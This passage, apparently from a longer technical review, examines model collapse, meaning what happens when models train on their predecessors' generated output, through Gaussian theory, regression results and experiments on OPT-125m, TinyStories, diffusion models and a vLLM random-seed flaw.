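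They also found that a prior belief or a penalty on extreme parameters can prevent collapse without any outside data. This worked in the Ising model but failed for a Poisson distribution with an exponential prior, where the fitted rate still went to zero. Adding one real example per generation prevented this. But for an event that occurs 0.1 times per example, their formula implies that the fitted rate is below 0.01 about half the time. Rare events therefore remain badly estimated for long periods, even though the chain never collapses permanently.

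Jangjoo and colleagues caution that large neural networks have far more parameters than the classical statistics in their analysis assumes. The single-example result describes the long-run behaviour of simple models and gives no basis for deciding how much human text a language model needs.

### Real and generated data without labels

Weighting requires developers to know which examples are real, and detectors of generated text make mistakes. Turgeman and Tirer study a loop in which the developer doesn't need to know. Each round adds a batch in which every example is either real or generated by the newest model. The developer keeps all earlier data, treats every example alike and fits a Gaussian to the whole pool.

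Let r_i be the real share of batch i, M_i its size and N_i the size of the pool once it includes that batch. The new real examples make up a fraction r_i M_i/N_i of the pool, and they remove the same fraction of the existing error in the mean. The error from the early rounds disappears in the long run only if these fractions add up to infinity:

Σ r_i M_i/N_i = ∞

Turgeman and Tirer prove that, in any number of dimensions, this condition is necessary and sufficient for each of three results: the fitted mean converges to the true mean, the fitted covariance converges to the true covariance, and the expected squared Wasserstein-2 distance goes to zero.

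Failure is much milder when old data are kept than when each new batch replaces them. If no real data arrive after the first M_0 examples, the squared error of the mean stays between σ²/M_0 and 2σ²/M_0 for every choice of batch sizes. Equal batches of M_0 give 1.64σ²/M_0, while many tiny batches bring the error close to 2σ²/M_0. Turgeman and Tirer call a loop collapsed if it does not converge to the truth, which is a stricter standard than requiring the error to stay bounded.

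With batches of equal size, M_i/N_i is roughly 1/i, so the condition becomes Σ r_i/i = ∞. Any fixed real share satisfies it, even 0.1%. The share may also fall to zero if it falls slowly enough. A share that falls like 1/ln i meets the condition, but one that falls like 1/√i shrinks too fast. At round 1,000, the real share is still about 14% under the first schedule and about 3% under the second. In simulations of 100,000 rounds, errors kept falling under the first schedule and levelled off above zero under the second.

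Convergence can still be extremely slow. With a fixed real share r, the remaining squared error from early rounds shrinks like N^(−2r), where N is the size of the pool, while the error from sampling new data shrinks like 1/N. Whichever shrinks more slowly determines the overall rate:

| Generated share of each batch | Squared error shrinks like | Growth of the pool that halves it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 1/N | 2 times |
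| 50% | (ln N)/N | slightly over 2 times |
| 75% | 1/N^0.5 | 4 times |
| 90% | 1/N^0.2 | 32 times |
| 99% | 1/N^0.02 | 10^15 times |

In practice, a model fitted to a pool that is 99% generated never gets much more accurate, and it may get worse first. In simulations that began with 20 real examples and added ten per round, the squared error rose by 25% when the generated share was 90%, and by 62% when it was 99%, before it started to fall.

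The table also shows when detecting generated data is worthwhile. Removing generated examples improves accuracy by at most a constant factor when they are a minority of each batch, but the benefit grows with the pool when they are the majority. With a million examples, 90 to 95% of them generated, perfect detection would help about as much as a thousandfold increase in the number of real examples. Dolezal and colleagues' estimate of 35% for new websites in mid-2025 is below the 50% threshold, while Graphite's count of new articles is close to it. The threshold comes from a Gaussian loop in which all generated data come from the newest model, so it is only a rough guide for the web, although Turgeman and Tirer found the same ordering by share of real data in an image experiment.

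Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, had already found the 50% threshold for the mean of almost any distribution. (Their bound omits the logarithm that Turgeman and Tirer include at exactly 50%.) They also show that when nearly all new data are generated, it is better to give each later batch only r times the weight of the first batch, which is entirely real, than to weight all batches equally. With no new real data, r is 0, so this weighting ignores every later batch and keeps the first fit, whose squared error is σ²/M, compared with 1.64σ²/M under equal weighting.

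### When the majority is wrong

Amin and colleagues then turn from averages to classification, where the same 50% threshold has worse consequences. They study empirical risk minimisation, choosing the model with the lowest error on the training data. Most machine learning works this way, including maximum likelihood.

Their counterexample uses only three possible inputs, −1, 0 and 1. The input 0 has probability 1/M. For large M, there is about a 37% chance that the first M examples don't include 0, and the classifier then has to guess its label. If the guess is wrong, each later example of 0 gets a wrong label from the current model with probability 1 − r, or the right label from the real source with probability r. Empirical risk minimisation chooses whichever label is more common for 0 in the pool.

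The lead of the wrong label over the right one is a random walk with drift, moving up with probability 1 − r and down with probability r. If r is below one half, the chance that the wrong label stays ahead forever is at least 1 − 2r, which is 80% when 90% of the labels are generated (r = 0.1). More data cannot correct such a run, because new labels are wrong more often than right.

In Turgeman and Tirer's loop, by contrast, even 1% real data eventually leads to the right mean. Every real example shifts an average, so a small share of them can slowly move it, whereas a majority vote changes only when the minority becomes the majority. This difference matters for facts that a model gets either right or wrong, although a language model trained by maximum likelihood learns the proportions in its data rather than only the majority answer.

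An algorithm proposed by Amin and colleagues can avoid this problem by comparing each label with the previous model's prediction. If the two differ, the label must have come from the real source, so the algorithm can use it to correct the previous model's error. The error then goes to zero for any positive share of real labels, at a rate of about 1/√n over n rounds of equal size. This assumes that real labels are never wrong and that all generated labels come from one known model. On the web, a disagreement could also come from a human error or another company's model.

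### A small share that never improves

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is much more pessimistic. It shows that even 1% synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. The paper studies a single round of linear regression on a mixture of real and synthetic examples, where the synthetic labels follow a slightly different rule from the real ones.

Let p be the synthetic share, and let D be the average squared difference between the two rules' predictions. With unlimited data, the model learns a weighted average of the two rules. Its predictions are off by a fraction p of the difference, so

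remaining squared error = p²D

Adding more data in the same proportions doesn't reduce this error, but at p = 1% it is only a ten-thousandth of D. If D is as large as the variance of the noise in the labels, sampling error exceeds it until the training set has about 10,000 examples per parameter. At p = 10%, that threshold falls to about 100 examples per parameter. A 1% share would therefore be hard to notice at the 20 tokens per parameter of the Chinchilla rule.

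*Strong Model Collapse* also concludes that weighting cannot solve the problem unless it removes nearly all the synthetic data. He, Xu and Cheng recommend keeping some weight on generated data because in their loop it is right on average and its errors shrink as the sample grows. In *Strong Model Collapse*, the rule behind the synthetic data differs from the true rule by a fixed amount, so any weight on the synthetic data leaves a permanent error. Larger models can make the damage worse if that difference is large, although the trend may reverse once a model has more parameters than examples.

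Barzilai and Shamir point to the same distinction. *Strong Model Collapse* has no loop, and its synthetic data come from a fixed bad source. In the loops with accumulating data, each new batch comes from a model trained on the pool, so if the pool becomes more accurate, the next batch does too. Old text from a weak model resembles the fixed source, since it stays as wrong as when it was written. If its share of the training data shrinks as better data arrive, the p² in the formula shrinks too.

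A recurring bias lies between these two cases, because the source keeps changing but never becomes correct. Suppose each model's output has a mean that is b too high. With unlimited samples and 10% new real data under replace, the shift of the mean satisfies

new shift = 0.9 × (old shift + b)

and settles at 9b. Under accumulate without new real data, the nth batch adds only b/n, but 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … has no limit. The shift therefore grows forever, though only logarithmically, and the π²/6 bound no longer applies. The table compares this bias with the loss of variance from sampling every model at temperature 0.9.

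| Scheme | Shift of the mean after 100 generated batches | Shift in the long run | Variance left after 100 generated batches | Variance left in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 100b | Unlimited | 0.003% | None |
| Accumulate | 4.2b | Unlimited | 66% | None |
| Replace with 10% new real data | 9b | 9b | 53% | 53% |
| Accumulate with 10% new real data | 3.1b | 9b | 74% | 53% |

In the last two rows, a batch counts as generated even though 10% of it is real. Turgeman and Tirer's condition holds in the last row, but the loop still converges to the wrong distribution. Their proof doesn't rule this out because it assumes that models reproduce what they have learned without bias. Over 100 batches, keeping old data limits the damage more than adding 10% new human data. In the long run, only adding new human data keeps the shift bounded and preserves some of the variance.

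## What experiments on language and image models show

The Gaussian analysis makes four predictions about models that train on their predecessors' output. If new data replace old data, the error should rise linearly with each generation. Larger samples should slow the rise in proportion to their size, and samples that grow fast enough should stop it. Keeping the old real data, or steadily adding new human data, should keep the error bounded. Experiments on neural networks support the last prediction well but the others less clearly, mostly because the networks degrade much faster than sampling error alone can explain.

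### The OPT-125m experiment

In the best-known experiment, from the *Nature* article, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m on the Wikipedia text of wikitext2, cut into blocks of 64 tokens. The fine-tuned model then generated the next 64 tokens after each block, using a five-way beam search. They trained the next model on these continuations, again starting from a pretrained model. They continued for nine generations and repeated the whole experiment five times.

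Before fine-tuning, the model had a perplexity of 115 on real test text. Fine-tuning on real text lowered this to 34. When later generations trained only on generated text, for five passes through the data, perplexity ended 20 to 28 points higher, a rise in loss of about 0.46 to 0.60 nats per token. The damage was minor in another setting, where every training set included a random 10% of the original data and training lasted ten passes. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the original data, because the number of passes also doubled.

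*Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (2026) recovered the perplexities from the published plots and found that they jumped at generation 1 and then changed much less, rather than rising in a straight line. At one point the excess over the first model fell to about a third of its earlier peak. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the same pattern in the 2023 preprint, where perplexity rose, then fell, and settled 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model.

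This is weak evidence against the random walk, because the experiment did not isolate the effect of repeated fitting and resampling. Every generated block continued a real passage, so real names and topics kept entering the loop. A model with no error would have reproduced wikitext2 exactly. The restarts kept each model near the same pretrained weights, and the researchers used real validation text to choose which model to build on. These features pulled the chain towards real text, while beam search pushed it away by removing unlikely phrases.

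Beam search also made the output repetitive. By generation 9, one continuation of a passage about church architecture had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Shumailov and colleagues penalised repetition to try to rule it out as the cause of collapse, and perplexity doubled compared with the original. The penalty did not change the number of samples, so the extra damage must have come from the way the models generated text.

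### Removing the prompts and the beam search

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, reran the experiment without either complication. The models generated every block without a prompt, at temperature 1, so no human text entered that way. Each generation still restarted from the pretrained weights and trained on 4,000 blocks, or 256,000 tokens. Over ten generations, perplexity on real text rose from 47 to 102, an increase in loss of 0.77 nats per token.

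If sampling error caused the whole increase, it added about 0.077 nats per generation. Under the d/(2M) rule, that implies an effective dimension of roughly 40,000, out of 125 million parameters. This is plausible for fine-tuning, but it is calculated from the measured increase, so it doesn't test the rule. A test would require a prediction made before the measurement.

Le predicted the loss of rare words in a simpler kind of model, a word trigram model trained on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* or Melville's *Moby-Dick*. Each generation had 30,000 tokens. The prediction used the population-genetics calculation from earlier, which treats the loss as the result of resampling word frequencies and has no adjustable parameter. After twelve generations on Darwin's text, 20% of the rare words from the first training set remained when the models were trained only on generated text, 49% when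 a tenth of each training set was fresh human text, and 86% when half was. The predictions were within 0.7 percentage points of the results for both books and every share of fresh text, so sampling error almost completely explains the loss of rare words in models that count words.

Resampling explains the neural networks less well. For OPT-125m without fresh text, it predicts that 33% of the rare words would remain after ten generations, but 59% did. The first generation lost slightly more than predicted, so something must have restored rare words later. Le attributes this to the pretrained weights, which bring back words that the training text no longer contains. A small transformer trained from scratch on single characters had no pretrained weights, and its share of rare words fell to 4% in six generations. Much of the loss came in the first generation, because the model misspelled most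 of the rare words.

Le also compared the effects of chance and a recurring bias in otherwise similar chains. Some OPT-125m chains kept a random half of the generated text, and 57% of the rare words remained, about as many as without any filter. Others kept the half that the model itself rated most likely. In those chains, 5% of the rare words remained, and the output had 267 distinct three-word sequences per thousand words instead of 940.

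### The rise is rarely a straight line

Chains that train every model from scratch are closer to the Gaussian loop, because they have no pretrained weights to limit their drift. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* reports such chains for language models with 9 to 125 million parameters. The original data were TinyStories, about 470 million tokens of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Under replace, each new model trained for one pass on a newly generated dataset of the same size.

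The smallest model, a 9-million-parameter version of GPT-2, had a loss of 1.82 nats on the original stories in the first generation. The loss rose to 2.39 by the fourth generation and 2.91 by the tenth, so it grew by about 0.19 nats per generation at first and about 0.09 later. At the early rate, it would have reached about 3.5 by the tenth generation.

The size of the rise is even harder to explain by sampling error. This dataset has about 52 tokens per parameter, so the d/(2M) rule predicts a rise of 0.01 nats per generation, or 0.03 for the fourth model. The measured rise was 0.58, twenty times larger. The rule assumes that the model can represent its training data and that training finds the best fit. A very small network trained on each story only once meets neither assumption, and the resulting errors recur whenever a new network is trained on the previous one's output.

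Damage builds up in other patterns in image and molecule generators. Nearly all of it came in the first generated round when a diffusion model that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules trained on its own output, and the next rounds added little. By contrast, errors accelerated in the two-layer networks of Dohmatob and colleagues and in Guo's Llama-2 chain. The clearest examples of linear error growth come from linear regression and from networks with a frozen first layer.

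### Larger samples help less than the theory predicts

The same TinyStories experiments also increased the sample size with each generation, while still discarding all the old data. The second, third and fourth models trained on two, three and four times as much text as the first. If each generation's error were inversely proportional to its sample size, the three rounds of generated data would add 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 1.08 units of error, compared with 3 units at a constant sample size. The damage should therefore have fallen to 36% of its previous size, but it fell only to 62%, from 0.58 nats to 0.36.

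If the error had shrunk only like M^(−0.3), as the Chinchilla fits suggest, 73% of the damage would have remained. The result lies between this prediction and the Gaussian one. Larger samples reduce the error, but a developer needs far more data than the Gaussian formula predicts. In the radiology chains of He and colleagues, a fivefold increase in sample size brought no visible benefit.

Neither experiment can show whether growing the dataset would stop collapse altogether, because both ended after a few generations and the TinyStories datasets grew only linearly.

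Changing the temperature affected the loss much more than changing the sample size did. When the 9-million-parameter models generated stories at temperature 0.3, the loss had risen by 8 nats to 9.85 by the tenth model, compared with a rise of 1.1 nats at temperature 1. A loss of 9.85 nats is not far below the 10.8 that uniform guessing would give.

### When the random numbers repeat

Some of the fastest reported collapses may have another cause, which turns sampling error into a bias. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) found this cause in vLLM, a program that researchers often use to generate text from language models. To choose a token, vLLM assigns a random number to every possible token, divides the token's probability by that number and picks the token with the largest result. This procedure selects each token with exactly the right probability.

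Researchers often fix the random seed so that they can repeat an experiment. If they give vLLM one seed for a whole batch, every text in the batch uses the same random numbers at the same position. A token with a favourable number is then chosen in many unrelated texts at once, and training on those texts makes it more probable. If the next generation uses the same seed, the same number favours the token again, by a larger margin. Each step therefore repeats the direction of the last, instead of taking a new direction as in a random walk.

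Liu and Han tested eight public models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. In each generation, a model continued the openings of 4,200 Wikipedia paragraphs, a filter kept 2,100 of the continuations, and a fresh copy of the original model was trained on them. They measured variety as the number of distinct four-word sequences divided by the total number of four-word sequences. For two of the models, they tried every combination of shared and repeated random numbers.

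| Random numbers | Variety after three generations, StableLM-2-1.6B | Variety after three generations, StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Same for every text, repeated each generation | 15.2% | 5.1% |
| Same for every text, new each generation | 95.5% | 98.1% |
| Different for every text, repeated each generation | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Different for every text, new each generation | 99.9% | 100.0% |

Seven of the eight models lost most of their variety when the same random seed was used for every text in every generation, but none of those seven did when each text had its own seed. The damage was also in the weights. When Liu and Han had the third-generation StableLM-2-1.6B model from the repeated-seed chain write with independent random numbers, one phrase still opened 46% of its texts.

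Using a new shared seed in each generation removes the bias but leaves a very noisy random walk. For a rare token, the sampling variance is about a thousand times what 2,100 independent texts would give, so the batch estimates the token's frequency about as well as two independent samples would. In two of three longer chains, a single phrase had spread by generation 8, to 15% of the texts in one chain and 30% in the other.

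The models still degraded when the loop used independent random numbers. Five of the eight drifted slowly. Over three generations, the perplexity of their output under a separate language model rose by between a third and roughly a factor of two. The other three became incoherent. By the third generation, 93% of the texts from Granite-3.3-2B contained long runs of symbols. The variety measure did not detect this because the strings of nonsense all differed from one another.

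Liu and Han also found the flaw in the published code for *Collapse or Thrive?* by Kazdan and colleagues, a main source of evidence that keeping old data helps. The script sent vLLM 64 identical empty prompts at a time with one seed, so vLLM returned each text 64 times. In the released data for one round with Gemma-2-27B, three quarters of the rows were texts that occurred 54 to 60 times. A training set of 12,500 examples made entirely in this way would contain only about 195 different texts. The number of rows can therefore greatly overstate the sample size M, though Liu and Han do not claim that the duplication explains the reported collapse.

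### Old data and new human data

Keeping old data helped in nearly every experiment. In the TinyStories chains, the fourth 9-million-parameter model had a loss of 1.74 nats when it trained on the original stories plus all the generated ones. This was slightly better than the first model's loss, partly because the larger dataset meant more training steps. In the chain that used equally large but wholly generated datasets, the fourth model's loss was 2.18 nats, so keeping the old stories lowered the loss by 0.44 nats for the same amount of data.

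*Collapse or Thrive?* found the same contrast when Gemma 2 2B (about 2 billion parameters) learned to follow instructions from about 12,500 examples. Over about twenty rounds, the error kept rising under replace but stayed roughly flat under accumulate. Duplicated texts may have weakened the generated data in these runs, as they did in the 27-billion-parameter runs, but the accumulating pool still contained the original examples.

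Keeping old data does not protect against every error. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* also trained variational autoencoders, a type of image generator that tends to blur its output, on 200,000 pictures of celebrities. Under replace, the models eventually produced only a single face. Under accumulate, the main differences between faces survived, but the error still rose slowly and details such as glasses disappeared. A recurring bias would have this effect, because its contributions under accumulate shrink too slowly to have a finite sum.

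Adding fresh human text also counters model collapse, and Le's chains are detailed enough to compare with the random-walk formula. The formula's scale in the table comes from the chain without fresh text, so only the other rows test the formula.

| Fresh human text in each generation | Perplexity after ten generations | Rise in loss, nats | Rise predicted by the random walk, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
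| None | 102 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 10% | 68 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 56 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 52 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Perplexity levelled off in all three chains with fresh text, as the theory predicts, but the levels were higher than predicted, by a factor of three or four with 50% fresh text. Restarting from the pretrained weights may explain the gap. If those weights slow the decline in later generations, the average rise in perplexity over ten generations understates the rise in the first few, which matters most when fresh text quickly removes old errors.

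Restarting training, rather than continuing from the previous model's weights, had mixed effects. Le trained OPT-125m on summaries of research papers from 2023 to 2026, with 30% fresh text in each generation. Compared with a chain trained only on fresh text, the extra loss on rare words levelled off at about 0.48 nats with restarts, but reached 0.83 nats and was still rising with inherited weights. Fresh text can take much longer to correct inherited weights because fine-tuning moves many of them only part of the way towards values that fit the new data.

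Inheriting weights helped in another of Le's experiments, in which OPT-125m learned where 2,000 fictional people lived, again with 30% fresh text. In later generations, models that restarted answered 19% of questions correctly, while models that inherited their weights answered 65% correctly, more than the 55% for models that restarted but saw only fresh text. Each generation's text mentioned many of the people only about once or not at all, so inherited weights helped by retaining information from earlier data. However, Liu and Han found no meaningful difference between restarting and inheriting weights for StableLM-2-1.6B over five generations.

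That store causes errors when the facts change. The Gaussian loop excludes this possibility because its true distribution is fixed. Le repeated the experiment with each person having a 40% chance of moving house between generations. Models with inherited weights gave an outdated address for 21% of people, compared with 8% for models that restarted and at most 3% for those trained only on fresh text.

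### More generated data is not always better or worse

*Collapse or Thrive?* also varied the amounts of real and generated text separately, using one round of generation with Gemma 2 2B. A small amount of generated text improved the model when there were about a thousand real examples or fewer, but generated text almost always made it worse when there were more real examples. In some cases, removing all the generated examples helped more than doubling the number of real ones did.

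The improvement came from information about real examples that the new model had not seen, which the generated examples carried because the model that wrote them had trained on the full real dataset. This information was very useful to a model with 128 real examples, but it added so little for one with 12,000 that the errors in the generated text outweighed it.

Turgeman and Tirer tested how the mix of real and generated images affects a diffusion model over several rounds of training. They started with 5,000 real photographs from CIFAR-10 and added 5,000 images per round until the pool held 45,000. In each run, a fixed share of the new images came from the latest model and the rest were real photographs, and training treated them all alike. The first model had a Fréchet inception distance of 33.8 (lower is better). The final score was 9.7 when all the added images were real and 13.5 when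 a quarter were generated. When all were generated, the score worsened to 39.7, though the increases became smaller towards the end.

These results follow the Gaussian theory closely, but the chain in which three quarters of the images were generated does not. Its score improved from 33.8 to 27.0 as the pool grew to 15,000 images, then stalled and ended above 27. The theory predicts that slow improvement would continue, with the squared error falling by a factor of about 1.7 as the pool tripled from 15,000 to 45,000 images.

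Turgeman and Tirer suggest that the simple training method and small model caused the stall, possibly through a recurring bias. If every model adds the same error b, a pool that is 75% generated settles at an error of 3b and one that is 25% generated settles at b/3, and using more images reduces neither error. But the training procedure also changed in this chain. From the fourth round on, its models started from their predecessor's weights with a lower learning rate, while models in the other chains always started from scratch. The whole stall falls in that period, and there was only one run, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

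### Generated text in real training sets

Most of these chains trained models entirely or mostly on generated data, which is far from what a large developer does. Even Pew's figures for AI-written web pages, 10% overall and more than a third among those newer than ChatGPT, overstate how closely training on web data resembles a closed loop. Bestvater and colleagues counted pages that AI had written or substantially edited, and an edited page can still contain much that only its human author knew.

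Suppose a developer nevertheless trained each model on entirely new data with these shares of generated text, all of it from the developer's previous model. In the Gaussian loop, the squared error of the mean would settle 1% above that of a model trained only on human data if 10% of the text were generated, and 12.5% above it if a third were. A recurring bias b would settle at 0.11b in the first case and 0.5b in the second. At these shares, both effects are far smaller than the collapse in the experiments.

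Developers also filter or replace web text, as DeepSeek's filtering and the fully synthetic recipe in *It's All Training* show. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, leading laboratories typically increase computing power, improve their data and build larger datasets that combine real and synthetic text. Meta trained its first Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

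Planned synthetic data can work well, at least for one generation. In the TinyStories experiments, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the data treated as real, and models with under 10 million parameters learned to write coherent stories from it. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were much stronger than those models and had learned from human text, so this success is weak evidence about what happens when models learn from others of equal strength for ten generations.

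Frontier models kept improving through 2026 while generated text spread across the web. This is strong evidence against the forecast that such text would soon make every new model useless. It is consistent with the Gaussian theory, which predicts endless decline only when each model trains solely on the previous model's output. When training also includes old data and new human text, and runs to trillions of tokens, the theory predicts very little damage from sampling error.

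Progress can also hide harm from generated text, because new models have had more parameters, more computing power and better training methods, any of which could outweigh it. To measure that harm, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the generated text and one with human text in its place, and compare their knowledge of rare facts as well as their average performance. In the experiments described here, the models trained from scratch had at most about 126 million parameters, and larger models were only fine-tuned.
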